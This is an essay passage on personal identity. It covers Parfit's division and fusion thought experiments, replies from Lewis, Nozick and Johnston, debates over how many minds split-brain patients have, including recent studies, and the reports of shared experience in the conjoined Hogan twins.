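One could say that Lefty and Righty are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't think this absurd, but he asks us to imagine that the two lead separate lives, change in appearance and meet years later as strangers on a tennis court. Someone watching would have to say that one person was playing against himself. Alternatively, two people might together make up a third, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. Then if they fought a duel, there would be three people fighting. (Zuboff's one-subject view gives yet another reason for saying that the narrator is both.)

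The American philosopher David Lewis proposed, more carefully, that Lefty and Righty were already two people before the operation. On his view, a person is made up of short-lived stages, as a road is made up of stretches. Lefty and Righty have different stages after the operation, but they share every stage before it. deRosset (2023) compares this with highways that coincide and then part. Lewis hoped to show that Parfit was right about Relation R and that common sense was right about identity, because any two R-related stages are stages of some one person.

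Parfit objected in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that the survivor may be the wrong person. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for many years. Before the operation, Lefty's current stage is R-related to stages of Righty decades later. If R is what matters, Lefty has what matters in his own survival. But Lefty will be dead by then, and only Righty will be alive. So in Lefty's case, R holds without identity.

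Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied by asking what Lefty could have wanted. Before the operation, one shared stage does the thinking for both men. It has only one set of thoughts, so it can't have one selfish wish on behalf of Lefty and a different one on behalf of Righty. The nearest it can come to an ordinary wish to survive is therefore a plural wish, which could be strong ("let all of us survive") or weak ("let at least one of us survive"). Lewis thinks it is weak. If it were strong, Righty would not have got what he wanted either, although he lives on for years.

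Lewis illustrates the weak wish with survival insurance from a science-fiction novel by Justin Leiber. Technicians record a customer's mind from time to time, and if he dies in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thinks anyone who would be fairly content with this policy has the weak wish.

This reply answers Parfit's objection, but it gives up most of what Lewis wanted to protect. Lefty now gets what he wanted because someone else lives on, which is very close to what Parfit had said. The proposal also makes the number of people in a room today depend on surgery that may happen next year. Parfit compares it to claiming that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945. If Ana were going to divide next spring, two people would already be feeling her toothache, so even whether each ache belongs to only one person would depend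 on the future.

### Surviving as neither

Parfit thinks the best description is that the narrator is neither man and ceases to exist. He considers this a choice of words, not a discovery, and calls the outcome "about as good as ordinary survival". Whether the old French Socialist Party ended when it split in 1881 could be an equally empty question, like whether the revived club was the old one. In My Division, one description fits the logic of identity better than the others, whereas any answer would be arbitrary in the middle of the Combined Spectrum.

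A ban on branching gave an odd result for Thomson's Nancy, and Parfit describes another. Suppose the traveller has woken up on Mars. Years later, scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, use the data from his scan to make a second replica. If branching ends a person's existence, the man on Mars stops existing at that moment and a new person takes over his body, though nobody on Mars notices anything. Williams had argued that this can't be right, because whether a future person is me should depend only on how he and I are related, not on what happens to other people.

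Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, rejected that rule in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a later person is me if he grows out of me and continues me more closely than anyone else does. His example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. If a few members keep meeting in Istanbul and believe that the rest are dead, they can reasonably call themselves the Vienna Circle. If they then learn that a larger group has been meeting in America all along, they may have to admit that they are only an offshoot. Nozick's rule allows the narrator to survive an unequal division as the closer successor, but in My Division the two successors tie, so he is neither.

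This gives a tidy account of identity, but it does not block Parfit's argument, which needs only that the narrator is neither man. It may even help Parfit, because if I can cease to exist through something on Io that leaves my body, my mind and everyone around me unchanged, it is hard to see why I should care so much about identity. Parfit concludes that Williams had found a plausible requirement on what matters in survival, and that Relation R can meet it but identity cannot.

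### Johnston and the freak case

Mark Johnston, in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997), objected that Parfit was drawing a general lesson from a freak case. Someone about to divide might reasonably extend his self-concern to both successors, since division is so much like ordinary survival, but it does not follow that identity is unimportant to people who will never divide. An example from a different argument of Parfit's illustrates the objection. If a container holds marbles that are all white except the last, the black marble refutes the claim that every marble is white, but the others are still white.

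This is a fair warning against hasty generalisation, but Parfit does more than generalise. He argues that people care about identity because it nearly always accompanies Relation R, and the twins example shows how people can mistake a reliable accompaniment for what they want. He also denies that identity and Relation R diverge only in freak cases. Identity is all-or-nothing, but psychological connectedness, which is one part of Relation R, weakens over any long life as people forget things and change their aims. This second reply goes beyond My Division, which shows at most that what matters need not hold between one person and only one other. Parfit admitted this limit in 1971, when he valued the case mainly for making the first breach in the belief that identity matters.

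Johnston also questioned a more general argument that Parfit gives for the same conclusion. In this argument, which Johnston called the Argument from Below, Parfit reasons that if identity just consists in certain other facts, only those facts can matter. In Parfit's example, surgeons could graft a paralysed man's head onto the body of his identical twin, who is dying of a brain disease. Some people who think that a person is a body believe that the man would die and the twin would wake up, falsely believing himself to be the paralysed man. According to Parfit, this only describes the fact that the man's head would have a different torso and limbs, which nobody thinks would matter much in itself.

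In his opposing Argument from Above, Johnston claimed that identity matters, and that the facts that make it up matter because they make it up. He added that if everything consists in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself, Parfit's reasoning implies that nothing matters. Parfit replied that he meant "consists in" more narrowly, as a relation in which anyone who knows the underlying facts and understands the concept can work out the rest. Facts about persons stand in this relation to facts about bodily and psychological continuity, but not to facts about particles. Even if we understood our concepts and knew how all the particles in a body moved, we could not work out everything relevant about the person.

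Parfit's strongest example is a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. If the heartbeat has no value in itself, he argues, it can't gain value just because it makes it correct to call the patient "alive". Promises seem to fit Johnston's view better. Anyone who knows the words, the circumstances and the concept can work out that someone has made a promise, and most people think it matters that she promised, though the sounds she made don't matter by themselves. Parfit could answer that what matters is that she deliberately led someone to rely on her, but it is unclear whether this reply works for every such example. Other critics include Susan Wolf and Robert Adams, who, according to Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, think that persons would be just as important if reductionism were true.

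### The glass tunnel

Parfit also described how changing his mind affected him. While he believed in a further fact, he felt imprisoned in himself. "My life seemed like a glass tunnel", he wrote, through which he moved faster every year towards darkness. When he gave up the belief, the walls disappeared. "I now live in the open air," he wrote. Other people seemed closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

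Parfit also came to think of "I shall be dead" as meaning that no later experiences would be linked to his present ones by direct memory or by his carrying out an intention. Less direct links would remain, since people might remember him or act on his advice. In the 1995 paper he wrote that, described this way, "my death seems to disappear".

Parfit made clear that he was reporting psychological effects and that other people might react differently. Hume's own arguments had left him gloomy and lonely until he dined and played backgammon with his friends, though Hume was doubting much more than the self. The effect was incomplete even for Parfit. He expected to feel afraid when he pressed the teletransporter's button, as he would at a skyscraper window while knowing that he was safe. He also expected that if he were facing torture, going over his arguments would stun his concern for a while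 before it came back.

The comfort Parfit reported finding in reductionism is neither a premise in his argument nor evidence that reductionism is true. The argument about division concerns the narrator's relation to Lefty and Righty, who each have his memories and half his brain. Ben has neither Ana's memories nor half her brain, so the argument doesn't imply that anyone should care more about strangers. In 1971 Parfit made the broader claim that belief in a special kind of identity makes people find self-interest more compelling than morality and leaves them more depressed about ageing and death. His account of his own moods can't establish that claim about people in general.

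### The Extreme Claim

The result also has a much bleaker reading. My Division implies that having two successors is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone could accept that comparison and conclude that ordinary survival is about as bad as people had thought division was. Parfit similarly says that, judged by what non-reductionists hope for, ordinary survival is little better than being destroyed and having a replica.

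This leads to what he calls the Extreme Claim, that without a deep further fact, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Swinburne uses it as an objection to reductionism, since he thinks continuity of body and mind has no value in itself. The American philosopher John Perry, a reductionist, defends a similar view. He thinks that I have some reason to prevent anybody's pain, and that learning a pain will be mine gives me no additional reason unless it will interfere with my present projects. On this view, Ana has as much reason to book a dentist for Ben's toothache next month as for her own, apart from any effect on her projects.

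Parfit once replied by comparing the further fact to the sun and the psychological continuities to the moon in daytime. The moon may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun sets, and the continuities may likewise have supreme importance once we stop believing in the further fact. He later withdrew this as a bad argument. Someone who thinks that only the further fact ever gave us reasons can answer that losing it does not make the continuities a source of reasons.

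Parfit also rejected an appeal to love. Parents have reason to care specially about their children without being identical to them, the argument goes, so Relation R might similarly justify special concern. But an extremist will also ask why anyone should be specially concerned now about a loved one's future. Love also differs from self-concern. A mother may be more distressed by her child's coming pain than by her own, but she can't anticipate feeling it. Parfit thought it possible that only the further fact could justify anticipation, in which case reductionists should perhaps stop anticipating their own pains.

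Evolution would have given us special concern for our own futures whether or not we had any reason for it, because animals without it would have been more likely to die before they reproduced. So the fact that almost everyone feels this concern doesn't settle the matter.

But someone who stops believing in souls may accept either the Extreme Claim, that he never had a reason for special concern about his own future, or what Parfit calls the Moderate Claim, that Relation R was his reason all along. Parfit thought both were defensible and had no argument to refute either. This seems right as far as division goes, because the argument shows only that the relation with Lefty and Righty matters as much as survival does, which leaves open how much survival matters.

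The Moderate Claim still conflicts with Sidgwick's view that prudence requires a rational person to give equal weight to every part of her future, apart from differences in how certain it is. Parfit argues that if psychological connectedness is one of her reasons for concern, and she is much less connected to herself in forty years than to herself tomorrow, it can't be irrational for her to care less about a pain in forty years. The natural objection is that her old age is just as much a part of her life as tomorrow is. Parfit answers that all of a person's relatives are equally her relatives, but nobody concludes that she must care as much about a distant cousin as about her own child.

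## Split-brain patients

One step in Parfit's argument about division relies on his belief that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. Neuroscientists have tested such patients since the 1960s and still disagree about whether this belief is true.

### The operation

The corpus callosum is a band of some 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Most epileptic seizures start on one side of the brain, and in severe cases they spread to the other side and the patient collapses. Cutting the band can stop the spread.

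People speculated about what the cut would do to the mind long before any surgeon tried it. Schechter (2018) recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that the self would become two, as a worm does when cut in half. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, was by contrast so sure his own consciousness would stay whole that he tried to persuade the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever fell incurably ill.

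Nobody took up McDougall's offer. When the surgeon William van Wagenen began cutting the corpus callosum in epileptic patients around 1940, the neurologist who examined them afterwards found very little wrong, perhaps because the cuts were incomplete. Bill Jenkins, who had the operation in 1962, showed the first clear sign of a change. A psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern, and he scored zero using both hands. Joseph Bogen, a neurosurgeon, and Michael Gazzaniga, a student of the biologist Roger Sperry, suggested that he use one hand at a time, and he did it quickly with his left hand alone. The psychologist objected that the rules called for both hands. Schechter says the psychologist was trying to test Jenkins, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were trying to test his right hemisphere.

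### One trial

What a person sees to the left of where they are looking goes first to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also mostly controls the opposite hand and identifies objects by touch through it. Usually only the left hemisphere produces speech. In most people, the corpus callosum shares information between the hemispheres so quickly that they never notice this division.

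In a typical experiment, a split-brain patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and the experimenter flashes the word "hat" to the left of it. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes a flash lasting a tenth of a second, which is too short for the patient to move his eyes and bring the word into the other half of his view. When the experimenter asks what he saw, he says that he saw nothing. When the experimenter tells him to feel among some hidden objects with his left hand and pick out what he saw, his left hand finds the hat, but he still insists that he saw nothing. The usual explanation is that the word reached only the right hemisphere, which could guide the left hand but could not speak, and that the denial came from the left hemisphere, which the word had not reached.

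Sperry got a similar result with drawings. He showed a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right, and the patient said he had seen a question mark. The patient then closed his eyes and drew a dollar sign with his left hand. When Sperry asked what he had drawn, he said without hesitation that it was the question mark.

Experimenters have to guard against cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere gets information from movements that the other controls. A patient who has seen "cat" in his left visual field might trace the letters with his left hand on the back of his right hand, which sends touch signals to the speaking hemisphere.

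Outside the laboratory these patients seem ordinary, and they say they feel unchanged. Some complain of trouble with the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt they are trying to button. Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a neurologist asking a woman how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and pushed them down. After several more attempts she held up three fingers with one hand and one with the other, and eventually burst into tears.

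### Nagel's missing number

Thomas Nagel asked how many minds such a patient has. Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five answers and rejected all of them:

1. The patient has one mind, which depends on the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere is an unconscious automaton. But reading a word and then searching for the object by touch takes too much understanding for that.
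2. The patient has one mind, again on the left, plus some conscious episodes on the right that belong to no mind. But those episodes fit together too well to be stray ones.
3. The patient has two minds. But the two sides cooperate so smoothly in daily life that it is hard to believe that the patient's family is living with two people.
4. The patient has one mind with strangely unconnected contents. But nobody can imagine what it would be like to see both a pencil and a toothbrush without seeing them together.
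5. The patient has one mind most of the time and two during experiments. But flashing words on a screen makes no change in the brain that could create a second mind.

Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits the patients. He thought that normal people also depend on cooperation between parts of the brain, and that they treat their own unity as the standard only because their parts cooperate better. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, points out that anyone who explains persons in terms of minds must then doubt whether "person" is a clear concept.

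Nagel's objection to the view that split-brain patients have two minds is probably the easiest to answer. Two minds that shared a body, a past, and almost everything they heard and looked at would have good reason to cooperate, and little occasion to disagree until an experimenter showed them different things.

### Four live options

Many neuroscientists and philosophers think that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. The best evidence is that the two hemispheres can do demanding work at the same time. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 experiment in which patients searched a display for a target about twice as fast when the display straddled the midline as when all of it was on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the display straddled the midline. Other patients remembered a separate sequence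 of patterns on each side, which healthy volunteers could not do.

Those who think split-brain patients have a single stream of consciousness explain the experiments in different ways. The philosopher Tim Bayne proposed that consciousness switches back and forth between the hemispheres, so that only one is conscious at any moment. The results of the search experiments are hard to reconcile with his proposal unless half of the search is unconscious. Others hold that a single subject sees both sides at once but cannot combine them, as in a film whose sound and picture are out of step. Healthy people may experience something similar. When they track several moving objects, each hemisphere independently follows the objects on its own side, yet they seem to see all the objects together.

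On a third view, the patient's stream of consciousness is single in daily life and divides only in the laboratory. Its defenders can say that eye movements normally give both hemispheres the same information, whereas the experimenter gives them different information. This explains why the division shows only in experiments, but it doesn't show that there was one stream before, because two hemispheres with the same information might have two streams that are exactly alike.

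Partial unity denies an assumption that all the other views make. Suppose a patient sees a pencil with the right hemisphere (A), has a bad headache that depends on deeper parts of the brain the surgeon left intact (B), and sees a toothbrush with the left hemisphere (C). On this view, A and B are parts of one experience, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. The philosopher Michael Lockwood took the idea seriously. It sounds impossible because nobody can imagine having A with B and B with C but not A with C. But someone who tries to imagine this is trying to have all three together, and the view denies that the patient has them together.

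A two-stream theorist will reply that there are two headaches, one in each stream, and that they feel exactly alike. No report from the patient could settle whether B is one headache or two, since the reports would be the same either way. Someone who thinks that one brain process produces one experience has a reason to favour partial unity if the hemispheres share the process behind B. Which processes they share is an empirical question, and mood, attention and coarse peripheral vision are candidates.

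### Two thinkers and one person

Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds. In her view, the patient has two subjects of experience and two thinkers, one for each hemisphere, each with its own perspective and intentions.

Her reason is that being a person requires self-consciousness that other people can engage with. A person can distinguish herself from others and answer for what she does. The two thinkers do not recognise each other, and neither can single itself out as one of two. Each takes itself to be the whole patient and regards the whole body as its own. When the left hand does something odd, the patient says "I don't know why I did that" rather than blaming somebody else. Friends and experimenters also treat the patient as one individual.

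One could object that two people don't become one by failing to notice each other. Schechter replies that each thinker lacks the capacity to distinguish itself from the other, and so isn't a person in the first place. This seems plausible for actual patients, but it makes the number of persons depend on what the thinkers can come to understand. If a right hemisphere learned to speak and began to call the left one "him", it is unclear why there would still be only one person.

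### Pinto's challenge

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the cut was complete. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) explains that they thought the tests were necessary because earlier researchers had described how patients' answers depended on which hand they used, but nobody had measured the size of the effect.

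The patients saw pictures and shapes on one side of a screen or the other. They reported where a stimulus was, how it was tilted or what it was, either aloud or with the left or right hand. On the standard account, they should have failed whenever the stimulus and the answer involved different hemispheres. But they did well above chance everywhere in the visual field, and the way they answered made no difference. This was true even when they were highly confident, and the researchers took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

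Volz and colleagues offered three other explanations. The patients may have been cross-cueing, which both had had years to learn. Tiny movements of the eyes or face could signal to one hemisphere where the other had seen something. Either hemisphere may also be able to point with either hand. Finally, connections below the cortex may carry crude information about location. Volz and colleagues also say that the patient in one experiment could report the location of a stimulus across the divide but not its identity, as they would expect from cross-cueing.

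Pinto's group replied that patients pointed to a location equally fast with either hand, which leaves little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could have made the cues very fast, and complained that the group had not published reaction times for the spoken answers. Such times can help show how a patient reached an answer. In 1971, a patient known as LB correctly named digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took longer for the larger ones. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

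In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who came from both sides of the debate, agreed that perception is largely split while the control of responses can remain unified, and that the evidence could not show whether consciousness is unified. They proposed a better test, in which the patient would silently choose among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to believe that the patient had a single mind. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) again concluded that automatic processes are split and conscious ones unified.

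### One centimetre of fibres

The newest evidence comes from patients who recently had the operation in Germany. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports brain scans of these patients. According to ClawLab Research's *Split-Brain Cases and the Unity of Consciousness*, there were six patients, four with complete cuts and two with partial ones. The scans measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain areas rises and falls together. After a complete cut, the usual patterns linking the two hemispheres largely broke down. They remained widespread after a partial cut, even in a patient who had kept only about one centimetre of the corpus callosum.

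That patient is known as BT. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that his surgeon meant to cut everything but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. The remaining fibres were in the splenium, at the back of the corpus callosum, which researchers associate mainly with vision. They therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested him at the bedside along with three patients whose cuts were complete. In these tasks, information had to cross between the hemispheres:

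| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | TJ (complete cut) | NR (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the spot on the other | 10 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ tried to name an object only once, because she said she felt nothing in her left hand and the researchers stopped. But when they touched that hand and let her answer with it, she could show where she had been touched. She got all 26 trials of this kind right, counting both hands.

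The number of patients is small, and BT is a single case. Researchers first tested him nearly six years after his surgery, so nobody knows whether he was unaffected from the start or his brain gradually rerouted signals through the remaining fibres. Rerouting seems more likely, since some patients with similar remnants had deficits when researchers tested them within months of surgery.

The two sides met again in March 2026 at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Miller reported that some of the German patients had repeated Pinto's task with eye tracking, and that he found no sign of unified control across the hemispheres. Edward de Haan, who had worked with Pinto, still argued that a complete cut need not create two conscious agents. Miller's result weakens Pinto's case, though differences between patients could explain some of the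 conflict.

Christof Koch argued at the same symposium that there should be a sharp threshold between one mind and two. On integrated information theory, which he favours, a conscious mind exists wherever a system's parts influence one another most strongly as a whole. As the surgeon cuts, the influence across the whole cortex falls, and at some point cutting a few more fibres takes it below the influence within one hemisphere. One mind then becomes two. BT's results fit this theory, but they also fit a gradual one on which a centimetre of remaining fibres is enough for nearly everything the tests measure. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to test patients with much less than a centimetre left and see whether they fail all the tests together or some before others. Parfit found it incredible that a person's survival could depend on such a sharp borderline, but Koch's threshold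 would at least have a cause that scientists could look for.

A follow-up study also shows that synchrony is not the same as communication. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts and two with partial ones, while they rested and while they watched films for fifteen minutes. Activity in the two hemispheres became more synchronised during the films. Two strangers watching the same film in different cities would presumably also show some synchrony, though they have separate minds.

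### Parfit's physics exam

In a thought experiment based on the split-brain findings, Parfit imagines that his hemispheres have equal abilities and that he can disconnect them by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last question and can't tell which is better. He divides his mind for ten minutes, works on one calculation in each half, and then reunites his mind to write up the better result.

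He does not feel himself divide in either stream. Each seems to continue directly from his earlier thoughts, except that he has lost half his visual field and can no longer feel or control one arm. In one stream he may see the other hand writing and wonder how the other calculation is going. Afterwards he seems to remember doing both calculations, each without being aware of the other.

The case concerns what unites a person's experiences at a single time. During those ten minutes Parfit has two sets of experiences, each unified within itself but not with the other. Both sets belong to him, so the fact that one person has all these experiences can't explain why there are two sets rather than one. Someone could say that each set has its own subject, but then his life would contain subjects of experience that are not persons, which Parfit found hard to believe. He preferred to say that several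 experiences can simply be the objects of one state of awareness. *Reasons and Persons* adds that this unity "does not need a deep explanation", in a passage that *Unity and Objectivity* (1994) discusses.

Strawson would have no trouble accepting two extra subjects during an exam, since on his view a human being already goes through thousands of short-lived "thin" subjects in an hour. Parfit's argument works better against the idea that one lasting owner holds a person's experiences together.

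Split-brain patients support part of Parfit's story. Their cases show that cutting fibres can stop experiences, or at least perceptions, from coming together, and that the person can carry on without noticing. But nobody has had a divided mind reunited at will. BT may have recovered from a partial disconnection over months or years, and he cannot report what two streams were like. Actual hemispheres are also unequal, because the right one rarely speaks, and they still share a brainstem after the cut. If partial unity is true, the patients don't have the two cleanly separate streams Parfit describes.

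### From two hemispheres to two people

Results from patients with a complete cut suggest that unity at a time depends on physical connections. The results are mixed, so it is reasonable to think that this unity comes in degrees. Information about an object's location often crosses between the hemispheres when information about what it is does not, and NR did better than TJ. McDougall's expectation looks wrong for perception, although he could still say that a soul owns both halves.

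Ana and Ben don't feel each other's toothaches because no nerve fibres connect their brains, so nothing in one person's toothache can affect what the other says, remembers or does. To conclude that they are two subjects, we need a further premise, that unconnected experiences cannot have the same subject. The one-stream and two-stream camps disagree about whether this holds for split-brain patients, and anyone who thinks that such a patient is one subject with unconnected experiences must reject it. Zuboff imagines a concert-goer whose hemispheres are disconnected, and uses the case to argue that an experience can be mine even if it is never connected to my others.

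The premise is still attractive enough that most people would need a strong reason to abandon it. If it is true, the counting claim is safe, and the boundary between Ana and Ben is as real as the lack of connections between their brains. But surgery could then in principle remove that boundary, so it is hard to see how it could be as deep as a boundary between souls. Testing this would require connecting two brains that began apart, and something close to that has happened naturally in the conjoined Hogan twins.

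## Joining two minds: the fusion thought experiment and the Hogan twins

If surgeons can divide a mind, perhaps they could also join two. Parfit's 1971 article describes a case of two people joining, which he called fusion. Their bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and then one person wakes up. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane retells the story with half of each person's brain joined in a new body, which is easier to picture and makes no difference to the argument.

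### What becomes of Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben fuse. As with division, the survivor can't be identical to both of them, and nothing makes the survivor Ana rather than Ben. So we have to look at something other than identity to judge whether fusion is bad for Ana. Memory causes little trouble, because the survivor could quasi-remember both lives in full, much as the physics candidate remembers doing both calculations after he reunites his mind.

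Character is harder to combine, because some of what Ana and Ben want will conflict. Parfit suggests that compatible desires would both survive. If the narrator of his example likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and his partner likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the fused person will have both tastes and both plans. Incompatible desires of equal strength would cancel out, and if one is stronger, it would survive in a weaker form. If the narrator hates red hair and always votes Labour, and his partner loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the fused person will be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

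Parfit thinks it is less absurd to regard fusion as death than to regard division that way, since Lefty and Righty are each just like the narrator and the fused person isn't. He still resists the idea, because many people welcome treatments that change their characteristics and desires, and he says that only the "very self-satisfied" would think of such a change as death. Someone about to fuse also has as much control over the resulting person's actions as someone about to marry has over the couple's. Two people could choose each other carefully before fusing, and might even try a "trial fusion". He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival can hold in degrees. Division could not show this, because each successor inherits all of the narrator's psychology.

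Parfit's analogies with character change and marriage are weaker than his conclusion. People who welcome a change of character usually want to lose a particular trait, such as a bad temper, but on Parfit's account a campaigner who fused with her fiercest opponent would stop caring about the cause she had given her life to. A married couple are still two people, who can argue and divorce. But these objections show only that some fusions would be much worse than others, which Parfit can accept. Ana would lose almost nothing if she fused with someone very like her, but might lose most of what she cared about if she fused with a fanatic. It is hard to find a point between these two cases at which fusion turns into death.

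Parfit supports the same conclusion by imagining beings like us except that they reproduce by dividing. The first being is as close to each of its immediate offshoots as anyone is to himself tomorrow. Memories fade and ambitions change with each further division, until the first being is as distant from a late descendant as Parfit is from his great-great-grandson. The two are still psychologically continuous but not connected.

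### One fibre at a time

Most philosophers who write about fusion assume that joining two brains would produce a single mind. Cochrane thinks they neglect an intermediate possibility, in which two people remain distinct but share some experiences. Surgeons might, for example, connect Ana's brain to Ben's with artificial nerve fibres, adding them one at a time while Ana has a toothache. With no fibres, Ben learns of the ache only if she tells him or he sees her face. With as many fibres as the corpus callosum has, their brains might be as well connected as Ana's own hemispheres are. Somewhere between these extremes, Ben will presumably start to feel the ache too.

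His wince doesn't show whose pain it is. The fibres might only let Ben know that Ana is in pain, as a dashboard light lets a driver know that the engine is hot. They might give Ben an ache of his own that feels just like hers. Ana and Ben might share one ache. Or there might no longer be an Ana and a Ben, only one subject with two mouths and a pain in one of them. Ben's mouth would say "ow" in every case but the first.

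Even if Ben feels the pain faintly at first and then more strongly, it does not become his gradually. Someone who has a faint ache has the whole of that faint ache, just as whoever is in agony in Parfit's exchange with Swinburne feels all of it. If anything here comes in degrees, it is whether there is one ache or two, and one subject or two.

Christof Koch thinks the number of subjects changes all at once, at a threshold, whether a brain is being split or two brains are being joined. In a conversation with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor published by Mind Matters (2025), Koch imagines linking their brains. Once enough fibres connect them, "Mike will disappear. Christof will disappear." A new consciousness takes their place, with four hemispheres, two mouths, four arms and four legs. Under integrated information theory, when conscious systems would overlap, only one of them is conscious. If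 that is right, Ana and Ben can never share a pain, because each feels only their own pain until the threshold is passed, when both cease to exist as separate subjects.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue by contrast that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate, or can fall between one and some larger whole number. Gradual linking looks like a good candidate. Our inability to imagine being one of one and a half subjects is as weak an objection here as it was to partial unity.

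A believer in souls can reject both answers and say that the fibres carry signals between two souls. Adding more fibres cannot merge the souls, just as a better telephone line cannot merge two callers. But fibres appear to unify experience inside Ana's own head. If cutting them can separate what her left hemisphere sees from what her right hemisphere sees, the believer has to explain why connecting two heads with fibres could never join what two people see.

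Egnor's response to Koch was that nature had already done the experiment, in the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan.

### Krista and Tatiana

The Hogan twins, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are joined at the head. Brain images appear to show a thin band of tissue running from one girl's thalamus to the other's, a connection no one had recorded before. The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays signals from every sense except smell to the cortex. The twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane (not the philosopher of the same surname), called the band a thalamic bridge. A surgeon his team consulted thought that separating the girls would require splitting the thalami and might kill them.

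Most of what we know about the Hogan twins' experiences comes from journalists and documentary makers. The philosopher Cochrane wrote in 2020 that the academic literature still contained no thorough first-hand scientific report. His own peer-reviewed article relies mainly on documentaries by Judith Pyke from 2014 and 2017 and on newspaper and magazine stories. He considers Susan Dominus's *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011) the most detailed of these stories. Dominus spent five days with the family when the girls were four. Film-makers pick the most striking moments and rarely show the times when nothing happened. Even the anatomy is less certain than many retellings suggest. Dominus showed neuroscientists one brain image out of hundreds, and many were inclined to believe in a live connection, but some of them were reluctant to confirm the details.

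The most startling reports are about sight. With her eyes covered, Tatiana can apparently say what either of Krista's eyes is seeing, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's. When the girls were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, stuck electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. He recorded a strong response from the part of Krista's brain that assembles images, and the test also worked with the roles reversed. He had not published the results when Dominus wrote about the twins. Scalp electrodes locate activity only roughly, and because the girls share a skull, some of the signal might have come from the other girl's brain.

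The informal tests are harder to interpret. The twins' neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey where Krista couldn't see it and asked Krista what it was. "Robin?" she said. The neurologist thought this remarkable. David Carmel, a neuroscientist at New York University, suggested that one girl might be picking up her sister's tiny movements through their joined heads. Similar cross-cueing complicates experiments on split-brain patients. His suggestion explains a guess at a bird better than it explains Dominus's report that a girl sometimes gave the exact name of a toy only her sister could see. On other occasions the girls failed, and the family thought that "tuning in" tired them.

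Touch and taste seem to cross between the twins more easily. Dominus saw each twin point, without looking, to the exact spot where someone was touching the other. When she tickled Tatiana's foot out of Krista's sight, Krista said, "Now do me." When Krista gulped juice through a straw, Tatiana put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* describes Tatiana crying "I hate it!" as Krista tastes spinach dip. Accounts differ on which twin likes ketchup. According to Dominus, Krista does, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Cochrane, citing a documentary, says that Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Perhaps their tastes changed, or someone mixed up the girls.

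When something injures one twin, both cry. In the 2017 film, Krista says that her sister has a headache, and almost at once both howl at the same moment. Tatiana later tells an interviewer that they both get the headaches. But when the twins fell while sledging and Tatiana landed on her bottom, Krista reported that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her, and that she had cried because her sister was hurt.

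They also share some control of their limbs. According to the 2014 film, scans showed that Tatiana's brain processes signals for both of her own arms, her right leg and Krista's right arm, while Krista's brain processes signals for both of her own legs, her left arm and Tatiana's left leg. Each girl can move these four limbs at will. Each also seems able to move all the limbs of her own body, so both girls can apparently move Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg. The film does not make clear whether the scans detected movement signals, sensory signals or both.

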